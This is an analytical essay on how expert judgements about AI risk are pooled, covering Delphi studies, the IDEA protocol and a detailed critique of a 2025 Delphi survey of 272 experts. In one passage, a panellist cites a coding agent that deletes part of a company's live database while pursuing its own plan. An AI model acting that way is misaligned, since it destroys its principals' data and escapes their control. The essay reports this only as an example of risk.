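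The essay's author replied to this objection that either average was defensible and that the full distribution mattered more. The distribution does matter if a funder can find out which level of risk it faces, since a 1% risk and a 50% risk call for different plans. Until it finds out, it still has to decide using the arithmetic mean.

A separate problem is that each run mixes answers from different people. If an optimist gives every step 10% and a pessimist gives every step 99%, their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. But if a simulation draws each step's probability from one of them at random, nearly every run includes at least one 10%, and the mean falls to 2.6%. Mixing is harmless only if a person's answer to one step doesn't help predict their answers to the others. The author checked the effect of mixing by multiplying each respondent's own six answers,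 though some data were missing.

| Average used | Steps mixed between people | Each person's own steps |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.7% | 17.3% |

Mixing therefore lowered the estimate, but the choice of average lowered it much more.

Almost all of the respondents had put the overall risk above 1.6% when asked directly. The essay attributes this to people being bad at multiplying long chains of uncertain steps in their heads, which is probably part of the explanation. But people may also give later steps too low a probability because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have happened, and some respondents' direct answers may have included routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out. The survey can't separate these explanations, so the low products don't show that the direct answers were too high.

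### The case against combining

Some researchers think analysts should often leave experts' answers uncombined. David Keith argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996) that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If the organisers of the invented panel add five experts who all say 0.1%, for example, the arithmetic mean falls from 21.2% to 10.7% and the geometric mean of odds from 5.3% to 0.7%, even though only the panel's membership has changed.

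In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*, Granger Morgan (2014) objects to combining the judgements of experts who have very different models of how the world works, especially when their answers feed into a nonlinear calculation. Suppose one expert expects no warning before people lose control of AI, while another expects ten years. The average is five years, which neither expert believes. A government that needs three years to prepare would conclude from the average that it can wait for the warning, but if the first expert is right, people would lose control before it began preparing.

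Analysts can instead work through the decision separately for each expert and see whether the answer changes. If a precaution is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.05%, all five members of the invented panel would support it, and nobody needs a pooled figure. If it is worthwhile only above 10%, only two would. The arithmetic mean would then be above the threshold, while the other three rules would give figures below it. An official who received only a pooled figure wouldn't know that the decision depended on the analyst's choice of rule.

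The usual defence of pooling experts' probabilities, as of pooling studies, is that decision-makers will combine the answers anyway, and a stated rule can at least be criticised. This is a good reason to calculate a pooled figure when the disagreement affects the decision, but not to publish that figure alone. A minister who can also see the individual answers and the reasons behind them can tell whether her decision depends on which experts she believes.

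### Reporting the spread

A range is the shortest way to report disagreement. The full range of the invented panel, 0.1% to 80%, depends on only two people, and adding experts can only make it wider. The range of the middle half of answers, 1% to 20%, is steadier, but it leaves out the person who says 80%, whose reasons a reader planning for the worst case would want to know.

Reporting results by group helps when groups differ. Hadshar reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. A single median of all 117 people would mostly have reflected the superforecasters because there were more of them. Professional groups can still contain several camps, so an analyst might instead cluster people by their reasons, such as whether they expect alignment to be easy. Clustering this way would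 better explain why people disagree, although in a small panel it is easy to find clusters that aren't really there.

Full distributions give the reader the most information, especially for dates. Suppose one expert expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2060, each give or take three years. Averaging their distributions arithmetically gives two peaks, so the reader can see both theories. Pooling them geometrically gives a single, equally narrow peak at 2045, a date that both experts consider almost impossible.

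Even a complete list of experts' probabilities for a yes-or-no event doesn't show how much new evidence could change each estimate. Two experts may both say 5%, one because she trusts a model that gives that figure, and the other because he sees a 90% chance that the risk is close to zero and a 10% chance that it is 50%. They should make the same bet today, but his estimate could move much further than hers as they learn more. Researchers can detect this difference by asking each expert what probability they would give if, for example, alignment turned out to be hard.

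## How a Delphi study works and how well the method performs

In a Delphi study, experts see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own answers before anyone calculates a final figure, whereas the pooling rules in the last section take those answers as fixed. The final figure in a Delphi study can therefore draw on knowledge that no single expert had at the start, but it can also reflect social pressure. Much of the research on the method is meant to separate these two influences.

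### The bombing experiment at RAND

The method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute founded to advise the US Air Force. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) reported an experiment that RAND ran in the early 1950s. The experiment used detailed questionnaires and controlled feedback to seek the most reliable consensus among a group of experts.

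*The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) describes a RAND study in which experts had to reason as a Soviet military planner would. They chose the best industrial targets in the United States and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. RAND could have collected a lot of data and built computer models instead, but the models would have been almost too large for the computers of the time and would still have depended on guesses about Soviet intelligence and policy.

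The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They answered five questionnaires, about a week apart. Borchers reports in *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* that their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and their last from 167 to about 360. The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2.

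The experts agreed more by the end, but nobody knows whether they were closer to the truth, because the attack never happened. Evidence about the method's accuracy has to come from experiments on questions with known answers.

### Four features and the failures they address

*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) lists four features that a procedure needs to count as a Delphi, each of which addresses a familiar problem with meetings.

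| Feature | What happens | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Experts answer privately, and nobody learns who said what | People defer to a senior or dogmatic colleague |
| Repeated rounds | Experts answer the same questions again | People defend a first answer to avoid losing face |
| Controlled feedback | A facilitator passes on the whole panel's answers | The most talkative members dominate |
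| Statistical summary | The final answer is a mean or median of everyone's last estimates | The group adopts a verdict that some members don't hold |

In a classical Delphi study, the first round has no set questions. Experts say which issues matter, and the facilitator turns their replies into a questionnaire. Most later studies skip this step to save time, so the facilitator decides what the panel will discuss. According to Linstone and Turoff, one common reason Delphi studies fail is that the facilitator specifies the questions too tightly and so imposes their own view of the problem.

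Suppose nine experts estimate the probability that an AI-assisted cyberattack will black out a large city for more than a day within five years. In the first round they answer 2%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 40% and 60%. The median is 15%, and the middle half of the answers runs from 8% to 25%.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of the Delphi method in which the facilitator asks people whose answers fall outside the middle half to defend or reconsider them. The expert who says 2% is an engineer who has worked in the control room of a power grid. She writes that operators can disconnect the control computers and run much of the grid by hand. The facilitator sends her argument to the panel without her name. The facilitator also sends her the argument from the person who said 60%, that many power companies install updates from the same software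 supplier. She had assumed that attackers would need to break into each company separately.

In the second round she raises her answer to 6% but stays well below the median, because her point about manual operation still seems right to her. The person who said 40% finds her point persuasive and comes down to 25%, while the person who said 60% stays at 60%. The nine answers are now 6%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 60%, with a median of 12% and a middle half from 8% to 20%.

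If the facilitator had shown her only the median, she might still have raised her answer to 6% because 2% looked odd next to 15%. The published figures would be the same, but she would have learned nothing about power grids. Readers can tell the two cases apart only if the study reports the panel's reasons.

### When does a panel agree?

Many Delphi studies report that the panel reached consensus, but that finding depends on how the study defines consensus. *Defining consensus* (Diamond et al., 2014) examined 100 Delphi studies. Of these, 98 set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. The most common definition required a minimum percentage of the panel to give the same answer, and the median threshold was 75%.

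Some Delphi studies use several thresholds for agreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) combined neighbouring points on a five-point scale, such as "likely" and "very likely". It called agreement high if more than 80% of the panel fell in the combined category, medium above 70% and low above 60%. In a small panel, a single person can change the label. With 22 experts, for example, agreement rises from low to medium when the number in the combined category goes from 15 (68%) to 16 (73%).

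Other teams look at how far apart the answers are. They might require the middle half of the ratings to span no more than one point (an interquartile range of 1 or less). The same ratings can pass this rule and fail a percentage rule, or the reverse. In the invented example below, 20 experts rate how important two policies are, from 1 (unimportant) to 5 (essential).

| Policy | Ratings | At least 70% answer 4 or 5 | Interquartile range of 1 or less |
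|---|---|---|---|
| A | Six 1s, four 4s, ten 5s | Pass (70%) | Fail (4) |
| B | Twelve 3s, eight 4s | Fail (40%) | Pass (1) |

Experts disagree sharply about policy A, but enough of them like it for it to pass the first rule. Nearly all of them consider policy B moderately important, but the first rule doesn't detect this kind of agreement. A team that picks its rule after seeing the ratings can declare consensus on either policy, so teams should publish their rule in advance.

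Vague questions also produce agreement. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 American survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% believed in it enough to let radicals hold meetings and express their views to the community. A panel could agree just as widely that AI companies should "manage risks responsibly" and then split over whether the companies should delay a product.

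Stability is a better reason than agreement to stop holding rounds. Answers are stable when they hardly change from one round to the next. If the six opponents and 14 supporters of policy A read each other's arguments and all repeat their ratings, the result is stable but the panel is still divided. Rowe and Wright say it would be a mistake to hold more rounds in the hope of forcing such a panel to agree. In *Delphi*, Dalkey treats a remaining spread of opinion as the normal outcome and does not try to reach unanimity.

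Researchers need to check stability person by person. If ten experts switch from yes to no while ten others switch from no to yes, the totals stay the same even though twenty experts have changed their minds.

Most Delphi studies run for only a few rounds. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that most of the convergence came between the first and second rounds. Rowe and Wright suggest that three structured rounds are generally enough, though they had little evidence to draw on. In one experiment, estimates improved up to the fourth round, while in another, accuracy rose until the third and then fell.

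### Experiments on accuracy

Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments that compared Delphi panels with two simpler alternatives. One alternative was the average of independent estimates, which is also what a Delphi panel's first round produces. In the main result, Delphi did better in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two, but the detailed findings are less impressive.

| Delphi compared with a simple average | Studies |
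|---|---|
| Significantly more accurate | 5 |
| More accurate on most questions, or by a margin that was not significant | 5 |
| More accurate only under some conditions | 2 |
| No substantial difference | 2 |
| Less accurate | 2 |

Two of the five clear successes come from the same team and may describe the same data. In one of the two conditional results, a second round improved predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would happen, which is what a panel on catastrophe has to predict. In the other, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over rounds on questions in their own fields but less accurate on questions outside them. That matters for AI risk because hardly anyone's field covers the whole path from today's AI systems to human extinction.

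Delphi has also been compared with ordinary discussion. It did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. In another study, it did better on factual questions but worse on forecasts. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), a report on a series of RAND experiments, had found that discussion tended to make groups less accurate and anonymous feedback tended to make them more accurate. This is fairly good evidence against just putting experts in a room and asking for a number.

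Delphi's advantage over other structured methods is doubtful. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, an earlier review by Rowe and Wright, found no consistent advantage. The closest rival is the nominal group technique, in which people estimate privately, discuss their estimates and then estimate privately again. It was more accurate than Delphi in two studies and less accurate in one, and three studies found no notable difference. Graefe and Armstrong (2011) compared Delphi, nominal groups, prediction markets and ordinary meetings, using 227 participants and ten factual questions, and found no significant overall difference. Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of independent estimates, while nominal groups and prediction markets were barely more accurate than that average.

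Most of these experiments tested something much simpler than the RAND procedure. Researchers often recruited students, asked them facts from an almanac, such as the diameter of Jupiter, and showed them the group's average without any reasons. A student who has no idea of the answer may sensibly move towards the average, but that average comes from other students' guesses. Experts who exchange arguments might gain more from the process, or they might gain less if they are more attached to their first answers. Rowe and Wright warn that future research could overturn their advice.

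In one of the studies that found no difference, the panellists all had the same information, so they had nothing to learn from each other in a second round. AI experts who have read the same papers would be in a similar position. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend a panel of five to 20 people with varied knowledge. Two experiments with panels of three to 11 people found no clear effect of size on accuracy, but larger panels can still be useful for comparing professions or describing the range of opinion.

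Feedback can't correct a mistake that everyone on a Delphi panel makes. Rowe and Wright describe a survey in which 80% of entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70% or better, when as few as 33% of new businesses survive. If those entrepreneurs had formed a panel, seeing each other's estimates would have reassured them. Asking what share of new businesses survives works better, because people tend to judge frequencies more accurately than the probability of a single event. Experts can't do this for AI catastrophe because there are no similar cases to count.

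### Sackman's critique

In *Delphi Assessment*, a report published by RAND itself, Sackman (1974) judged the method by the standards of psychological testing and experimental design. He concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that researchers should replace it with more rigorous questionnaires, except perhaps as an informal way of generating ideas. His book *Delphi Critique* argues that studies had no repeatable way of choosing experts, and that the experts' answers were often indistinguishable from those of laypeople. It also argues that facilitators presented raw opinion as systematic prediction and produced a "specious consensus" by group suggestion. Sackman further objected that anonymity, though meant to protect honest opinion, left participants unaccountable for careless answers.

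Helmer, who had run the first Delphi experiment with Dalkey, called this a "singularly vituperative attack", and in 1975 a leading forecasting journal devoted an entire issue to responses. Linstone and Turoff answered part of it more usefully, arguing that every committee and study group has trouble choosing good members, and that one badly designed Delphi study is not representative of the rest.

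Their reply is partly fair, but a committee doesn't usually present its opinion as a measurement. A Delphi study that reports a median and an interquartile range encourages readers to trust the numbers, so it should at least state how it chose its experts and whom it failed to recruit. The facilitator can also reduce the accountability problem by publishing the members' names and reasons without linking the two.

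Sackman was right that Delphi's accuracy had little validation in 1974, and later experiments have only partly addressed his criticism. They show that Delphi often improves on a simple average on questions with known answers. The study of computing staff and naval personnel also suggests that expertise can matter, though Rowe and Wright note that expertise generally helps more with assessing the present than with predicting change. None of this validates a panel's estimate of an unprecedented event decades away. Sackman's proposed replacement, a better questionnaire, would not validate it either. It would record each expert's opinion more reliably, but it would not let the engineer find out about the shared software supplier.

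### Moving towards the majority

Delphi participants answer anonymously, but the feedback still shows them which opinion is popular. In 1996, Rowe and Wright tested how feedback affects forecasts by comparing three groups. One answered again without feedback, another saw the group's averages, and the third saw other people's reasons but no averages. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the other two groups did, but only their changes tended to improve accuracy. In two earlier experiments by other researchers, people given feedback did no better than people who were simply asked again, and sometimes did worse.

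A little arithmetic shows how misleading convergence can be. Suppose each of the nine experts on the power grid panel ignores the arguments and moves some fraction *s* of the way towards the median:

new answer = old answer + *s* × (median − old answer)

If *s* is one-half, the 2% becomes 8.5%, the 60% becomes 37.5%, and the middle half of the answers narrows from 8%–25% to 11.5%–20%. Half of the disagreement seems to have disappeared, which makes the panel look more certain. But its answer is no better, because everyone who started above or below the median stays on the same side of it, and the median remains exactly 15%.

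The median stays the same even if some people move further towards it than others, as long as nobody moves past it. So if the median improves, something other than attraction to it must have caused the change, such as a new argument or a second look at the question. The mean can improve more easily, because it shifts towards the better-informed answers if people who know the subject keep their answers while those who are guessing move towards them. Dalkey's 1969 experiments give some support for this, since how much people changed their answers depended on their distance from the truth as well as from the median.

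The usual response to the criticism that Delphi studies encourage conformity is to give the panel reasons as well as numbers. The classical procedure asks only people with extreme answers to explain themselves. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking everyone, because two experts can give the same answer for different reasons. A facilitator could also withhold the median until the panel has read the arguments. Reading them takes time, and on a large panel nobody will read every comment, so the facilitator has to summarise them and could favour one side.

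### Who leaves between rounds

Experts often drop out between rounds, and *The Delphi method*, a chapter in an OTexts forecasting textbook, warns that more rounds mean more dropouts. Linstone and Turoff describe how dropouts can produce an artificial consensus. If a facilitator ignores disagreements, discouraged dissenters leave, and the remaining experts agree with each other.

Of the 20 experts, 14 rated policy A 4 or 5. If four of the six opponents don't return, support rises from 70% to 88% without anyone changing their mind. Under the thresholds that Ojanen and colleagues used, that would change the panel's result from low agreement to high.

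Dropouts don't necessarily harm a Delphi study. Rowe and Wright point out that accuracy should improve if the worst panellists leave, but those who leave may simply be the busiest or most impatient. They call this an open empirical question. Meanwhile, researchers can compare the first-round answers of those who left with those who stayed, and calculate changes of opinion only for people who answered both times. To keep panellists from leaving, Linstone and Turoff recommend treating them as consultants and paying them, unless the study is already part of their job.

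### The policy Delphi

Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 for researchers who want to find disagreement, particularly on questions with no single correct answer. The facilitator recruits people with different interests and asks them to rate each policy on several scales, such as likelihood, desirability and importance, and to explain their ratings. Separate scales can show that two experts who both think a ban on some AI system is unlikely disagree about whether it would be a good thing, which a single question about "support" might hide.

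A policy Delphi can report agreement, but a well-explained disagreement also counts as a result. Researchers therefore use procedures that would undermine a conventional Delphi. In the second round of their study of European AI governance, Ojanen and colleagues let new people join, asked different questions and passed on only general findings from the first round. This brought in more points of view, but it also meant that the study could not measure whether hearing the arguments changed anyone's mind. Its levels of agreement are therefore closer to the results of a one-time survey than to the outcome of a debate.

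### The IDEA protocol

Researchers in Australia developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) for numerical estimates. Each expert first investigates the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate and their confidence, as a percentage, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Asking for the extremes first discourages experts from settling on one number and then adding a narrow margin around it.

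The facilitator then shows the group its anonymous answers and leads a discussion, in person or online. Experts compare evidence, look for reasons the true value might be higher or lower, and sort out differences in how they read the question. They don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these, often by taking a simple average.

Before combining the ranges, the analyst has to put them on the same footing, because one expert may be 60% confident in a range and another 90%. If *B* is the best estimate, *L* and *U* are the lower and upper values, *C* is the stated confidence and *S* is the level the analyst wants, then:

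adjusted lower value = B − (B − L) × S/C

adjusted upper value = B + (U − B) × S/C

If an expert gives a best estimate of 20 and a range of 10 to 40 with 60% confidence, the corresponding 80% range is about 7 to 47. This calculation assumes that the range widens in proportion to the confidence level, which is convenient but only approximate.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* tested the method by having 76 people, in eight groups, estimate the outcomes of 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled judgements were almost always better than those of individuals, and discussion followed by a second estimate improved both. The events happened soon enough for the researchers to score the answers, so this is better evidence than an almanac quiz, although scientists were already monitoring the reef closely.

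IDEA allows a fuller exchange of reasons than Delphi but protects less against dominant personalities. That could suit AI risk, where experts often mean different things by the same words and a conversation can clear this up faster than another questionnaire. The mixed results for nominal groups, which also talk between private estimates, give no strong reason to expect the discussion to make experts' forecasts more accurate.

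## The 2025 Delphi study of 272 experts on 24 AI risks

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked a Delphi panel to assess the 24 risk categories of the AI Risk Repository, and published the results in June 2026. To help governments and companies decide which risks to address first, they asked how bad each risk could get, who is exposed to it and who should address it. Their main finding is that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. That figure depends heavily on how the researchers defined a catastrophe and asked about it.

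### The panel and its three rounds

The researchers emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, published a self-nomination form, and approached people through professional networks. They could track invitations only for the first two methods, which covered 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 panellists (40% of the total) presumably came through the form and the networks, and it is unknown how many people saw those invitations but didn't respond.

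Panellists needed either three substantial research contributions on AI risk or governance, or two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory, a think tank or a government AI agency. Most of them (228 of 272) had both. They came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe, and only two panellists were in Africa. Of the full panel, 102 worked for universities, 12 for governments and nine for frontier AI companies.

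Each expert rated severity, vulnerability and responsibility only for the risks they said they knew about. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The experts made 2,296 selections in total, so the average panellist claimed knowledge of more than eight of the 24 risks, which is a lot for a specialist. Saeri and colleagues wanted specialists because telling 24 technical categories apart takes knowledge that generalist forecasters lack. They concede that specialists may be especially worried about their own fields, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

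The rounds took place online in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all three. In the later rounds, panellists saw charts of everyone's ratings and read each other's anonymised comments. A language model wrote part of this feedback, such as the summary that appeared above the experts' comments on the risk that AI pursues its own goals. One panellist objected to a view reported in that summary, that AI systems have no real goals, and gave the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's live database while carrying out a step in its own plan, which does damage whatever one calls the agent's motive. Delphi studies are meant to produce such exchanges, but panellists short of time may have read only the summary, in which case the model's output largely determined which arguments they saw.

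Each person also got the form back with their earlier answers filled in. This saved work, but someone in a hurry could leave the answers as they were, so an unchanged rating is weak evidence that the person reconsidered it. The paper and its supplement don't report how far ratings moved between rounds, or whether the 58 people who left had answered differently from those who stayed. The team has made its data public, so others could check. The published comments show that at least some people changed their minds. One expert raised their rating of the vulnerability of schools and universities to risks from interacting AI agents from "minimally" to "highly" after reading other people's reasons. Another revised the scores for competition between developers after deciding that it could lead to quite severe accidents. Others wrote that they stood by their first estimates.

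### How the experts rated severity

Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years for every risk. The scale described each level for ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or slight irregularities |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
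| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The experts did this under two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continue their current practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

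The team then calculated two figures for each risk. One is the average number of points that experts put on the catastrophic level. The other is expected severity, which weights the levels from 1 to 5 by their points. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart from the research group behind the study, gives the example of an expert who puts 20% on negligible, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic:

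expected severity = (0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

Very different beliefs can produce the same score. Someone who is certain of substantial harm scores 3, and so does someone who splits the points equally between negligible and catastrophic. In a comment on AI misalignment, one panellist explained that people who expect a single superintelligent system tend to split their points between the extremes, since such a system would be either safe or disastrous. This panellist expected many narrower systems to cause many smaller failures, so put more points in the middle.

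### The most severe risks

These are the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
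| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, hack computers or design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own aims or an accident. "False information" excludes deliberate disinformation.

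The order of the five means very little, because the highest and lowest differ by only 0.05 points. The interval for false information extends below 10%, so a different panel of similar experts might well have left it out of the 18.

In the mitigation scenario, expected severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%: the three in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The environmental figure comes from the smallest group of raters. The chance of catastrophe fell most for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, by about ten percentage points each. Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why it fell most for the riskiest categories, but the survey data can't distinguish between them. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way,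 or the figures may have had more room to fall.

The survey also can't show which measures the experts had in mind. In the published comments on misalignment, one person's mitigations included slowing AI progress and forcing laboratories to adopt basic security. For loss of human agency, another imagined labels showing where content came from, takedowns and choice screens. A third objected to the word "cost-effective", saying that nobody runs nuclear safety that way. The team deliberately kept the description short, because a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored people on a number that meant little to them. That is a reasonable worry, but with so short a description, the gap between the scenarios shows only that experts expect some sort of effort to help. The team didn't ask whether any particular measure would work.

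All 272 experts also saw the whole list of risks and picked up to three that worried them most.

| Risk | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, and even the most popular choice got only about twice that. Two of the five most severe risks, competitive dynamics and false information, are missing from this list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. This may partly reflect the different criteria people used. One panellist chose overreliance because it takes hold gradually and is hard to reverse, and deliberately left out probable harms that existing institutions would deal with. Another chose biased systems,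 scams and misinformation because they are already doing damage.

### What counted as a catastrophe

Financial losses are by far the easiest way to reach the catastrophic level, which requires a loss of $100 billion over five years, or $20 billion a year. One panellist wrote that AI-assisted scams already cost more than that, and another wrote the same about cyberattacks that involve AI. If they are right, a catastrophe in these categories is close to certain, and estimates near 20% are far too low. The experts who gave low estimates must have either doubted those cost figures or been thinking of something worse, such as mass deaths. A third panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would be "catastrophic" even if AI had made society as a whole much better off.

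The scale also weighs financial losses against deaths differently at different levels. The severe level starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death. The next level, catastrophic, starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Relative to deaths, a financial loss therefore counts ten times as heavily at the catastrophic threshold, which was used for the headline result, as at the severe threshold.

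The scale has a gap just below that threshold. The catastrophic level first started at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey by talking through their answers aloud thought this was too low. Estimates of current annual damage were already higher, and researchers on global catastrophes tend to start at $100 billion or more. The team raised the threshold but left the severe level ending at $10 billion. A panellist then asked which level to choose for a loss in between. Anyone who expected a $50 billion loss had to pick one of the two, and the results don't show which they chose. Saeri and colleagues say another level would have made the task harder without making it much more precise. This seems least convincing for risks like fraud and unemployment, where an expert might expect losses of tens of billions.

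The bottom of the scale is set too low for global risks. Negligible harm means a loss of less than $10,000 and no worse than minor injuries. Nearly every risk on the list will exceed that worldwide within five years, and many already have. One expert noted that a lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases could cost a client $10,000 in a single lawsuit. Several experts gave the lowest levels no points. People who are unsure how to divide points among categories often split them roughly equally. An equal split would put 20% on catastrophe across all five levels, or 33% if the bottom two are ruled out. The highest average in the study was 21.5%. A scale with different levels could therefore have produced noticeably different figures, even if the experts weren't guessing. The tendency towards equal shares might also help explain why all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe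 even with mitigations. One of those risks is exposure to toxic content, which a panellist who rated it described as unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own within five years.

Finally, neither scenario describes a world without AI, and the survey didn't say whether to count all the harm in which AI is involved or only the extra harm it causes. Criminals would commit fraud and governments would spread propaganda without AI, and one panellist described environmental damage as severe before AI added to it. Another panellist illustrated the difficulty with a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. It works less well for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and some die waiting. But the alternative may be an expensive blood test that these patients' insurance wouldn't cover. How harmful the formula seems depends heavily on whether you compare it with a perfect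 test or with no test.

### Why the risks can't be added up

If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation. They never asked for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the risks are probably correlated. Many of the categories also overlap. The researchers say that using AI to make a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Someone else could blame the same attack on competition between companies, or on governments that failed to regulate them. At the other extreme, if every catastrophe fell under dangerous capabilities as well as its own category, the combined chance would be just 21.5%. The survey's figures are compatible with anything in this range.

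Several of the 24 risks are mainly causes of the others. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, told MIT Sloan that competitive dynamics is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Experts took different approaches to scoring these risks. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe releases. Another gave lack of transparency low figures, reasoning that it did little harm in itself and that other categories covered its consequences. Both approaches are sensible, but a government can't tell from averages that mix them whether to work on the cause or the consequence.

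The overlap matters less if the figures are used only as a rough ranking. Even then, each risk had its own group of raters, so a difference between two risks' figures may partly reflect who rated them. The top-three question avoids this problem because everyone chose from the same list. Weapons, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities rank near the top on both measures, which is somewhat reassuring.

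### Averages without agreement

The published chances of catastrophe are arithmetic means, which a few very high answers can pull up. Suppose ten experts answered 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 50% and 80%. The mean would be 21.5%, the same as for dangerous capabilities, but the median would be only 10%. The paper doesn't give the median chance of catastrophe for each risk, so readers can't tell how close the real answers come to this pattern. The spread may be wide, since Saeri and colleagues report that their experts "diverge sharply" on how likely catastrophe is. For governance failure, the mean was about 14%, but one expert answered 40%.

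The researchers didn't apply a consensus criterion to severity. They argue that the usual rules count how many people chose the same category, whereas their experts spread points over several. Forcing each expert to choose one level would have hidden their uncertainty, which is a good reason not to use the usual rules. But the researchers could have set a different criterion, such as requiring three-quarters of the experts to put at least 5% on catastrophe, or reported the range of the middle half of the answers next to each mean. The study shows that the experts' average probability of catastrophe was 10% or more for 18 risks, but it doesn't show that they agreed on this.

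### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The panel also rated seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. AI users, and members of the public who are affected by AI without using it, got median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. The public's responsibility rating was usually 2 or 3. Companies that develop general-purpose AI got 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies got the same on most risks. The companies that supply computing power and data mostly got 2 for vulnerability.

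The team did set a consensus criterion for these ratings, but the paper and supplement state it inconsistently. Both require at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median. The paper's methods section also requires more than 60% to be exactly on the median, while the supplement requires more than 50%. If 55% of experts answer 4, 20% answer 3, 20% answer 5 and 5% answer 2, the panel reaches consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the paper's. The chart captions give only the 90% rule. The researchers argue that requiring 90% of people to give the same answer would be too strict, and that counting an even split over three neighbouring answers as consensus would be too lax.

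Experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues take this to mean that experts agree most about the extremes. That may be true, but the second part of the rule, if they applied it, favours this result. The median can only be "extremely vulnerable" if at least half the panel chose that answer, which is nearly enough to meet the requirement, whereas it can be "moderately vulnerable" when hardly anyone chose that answer.

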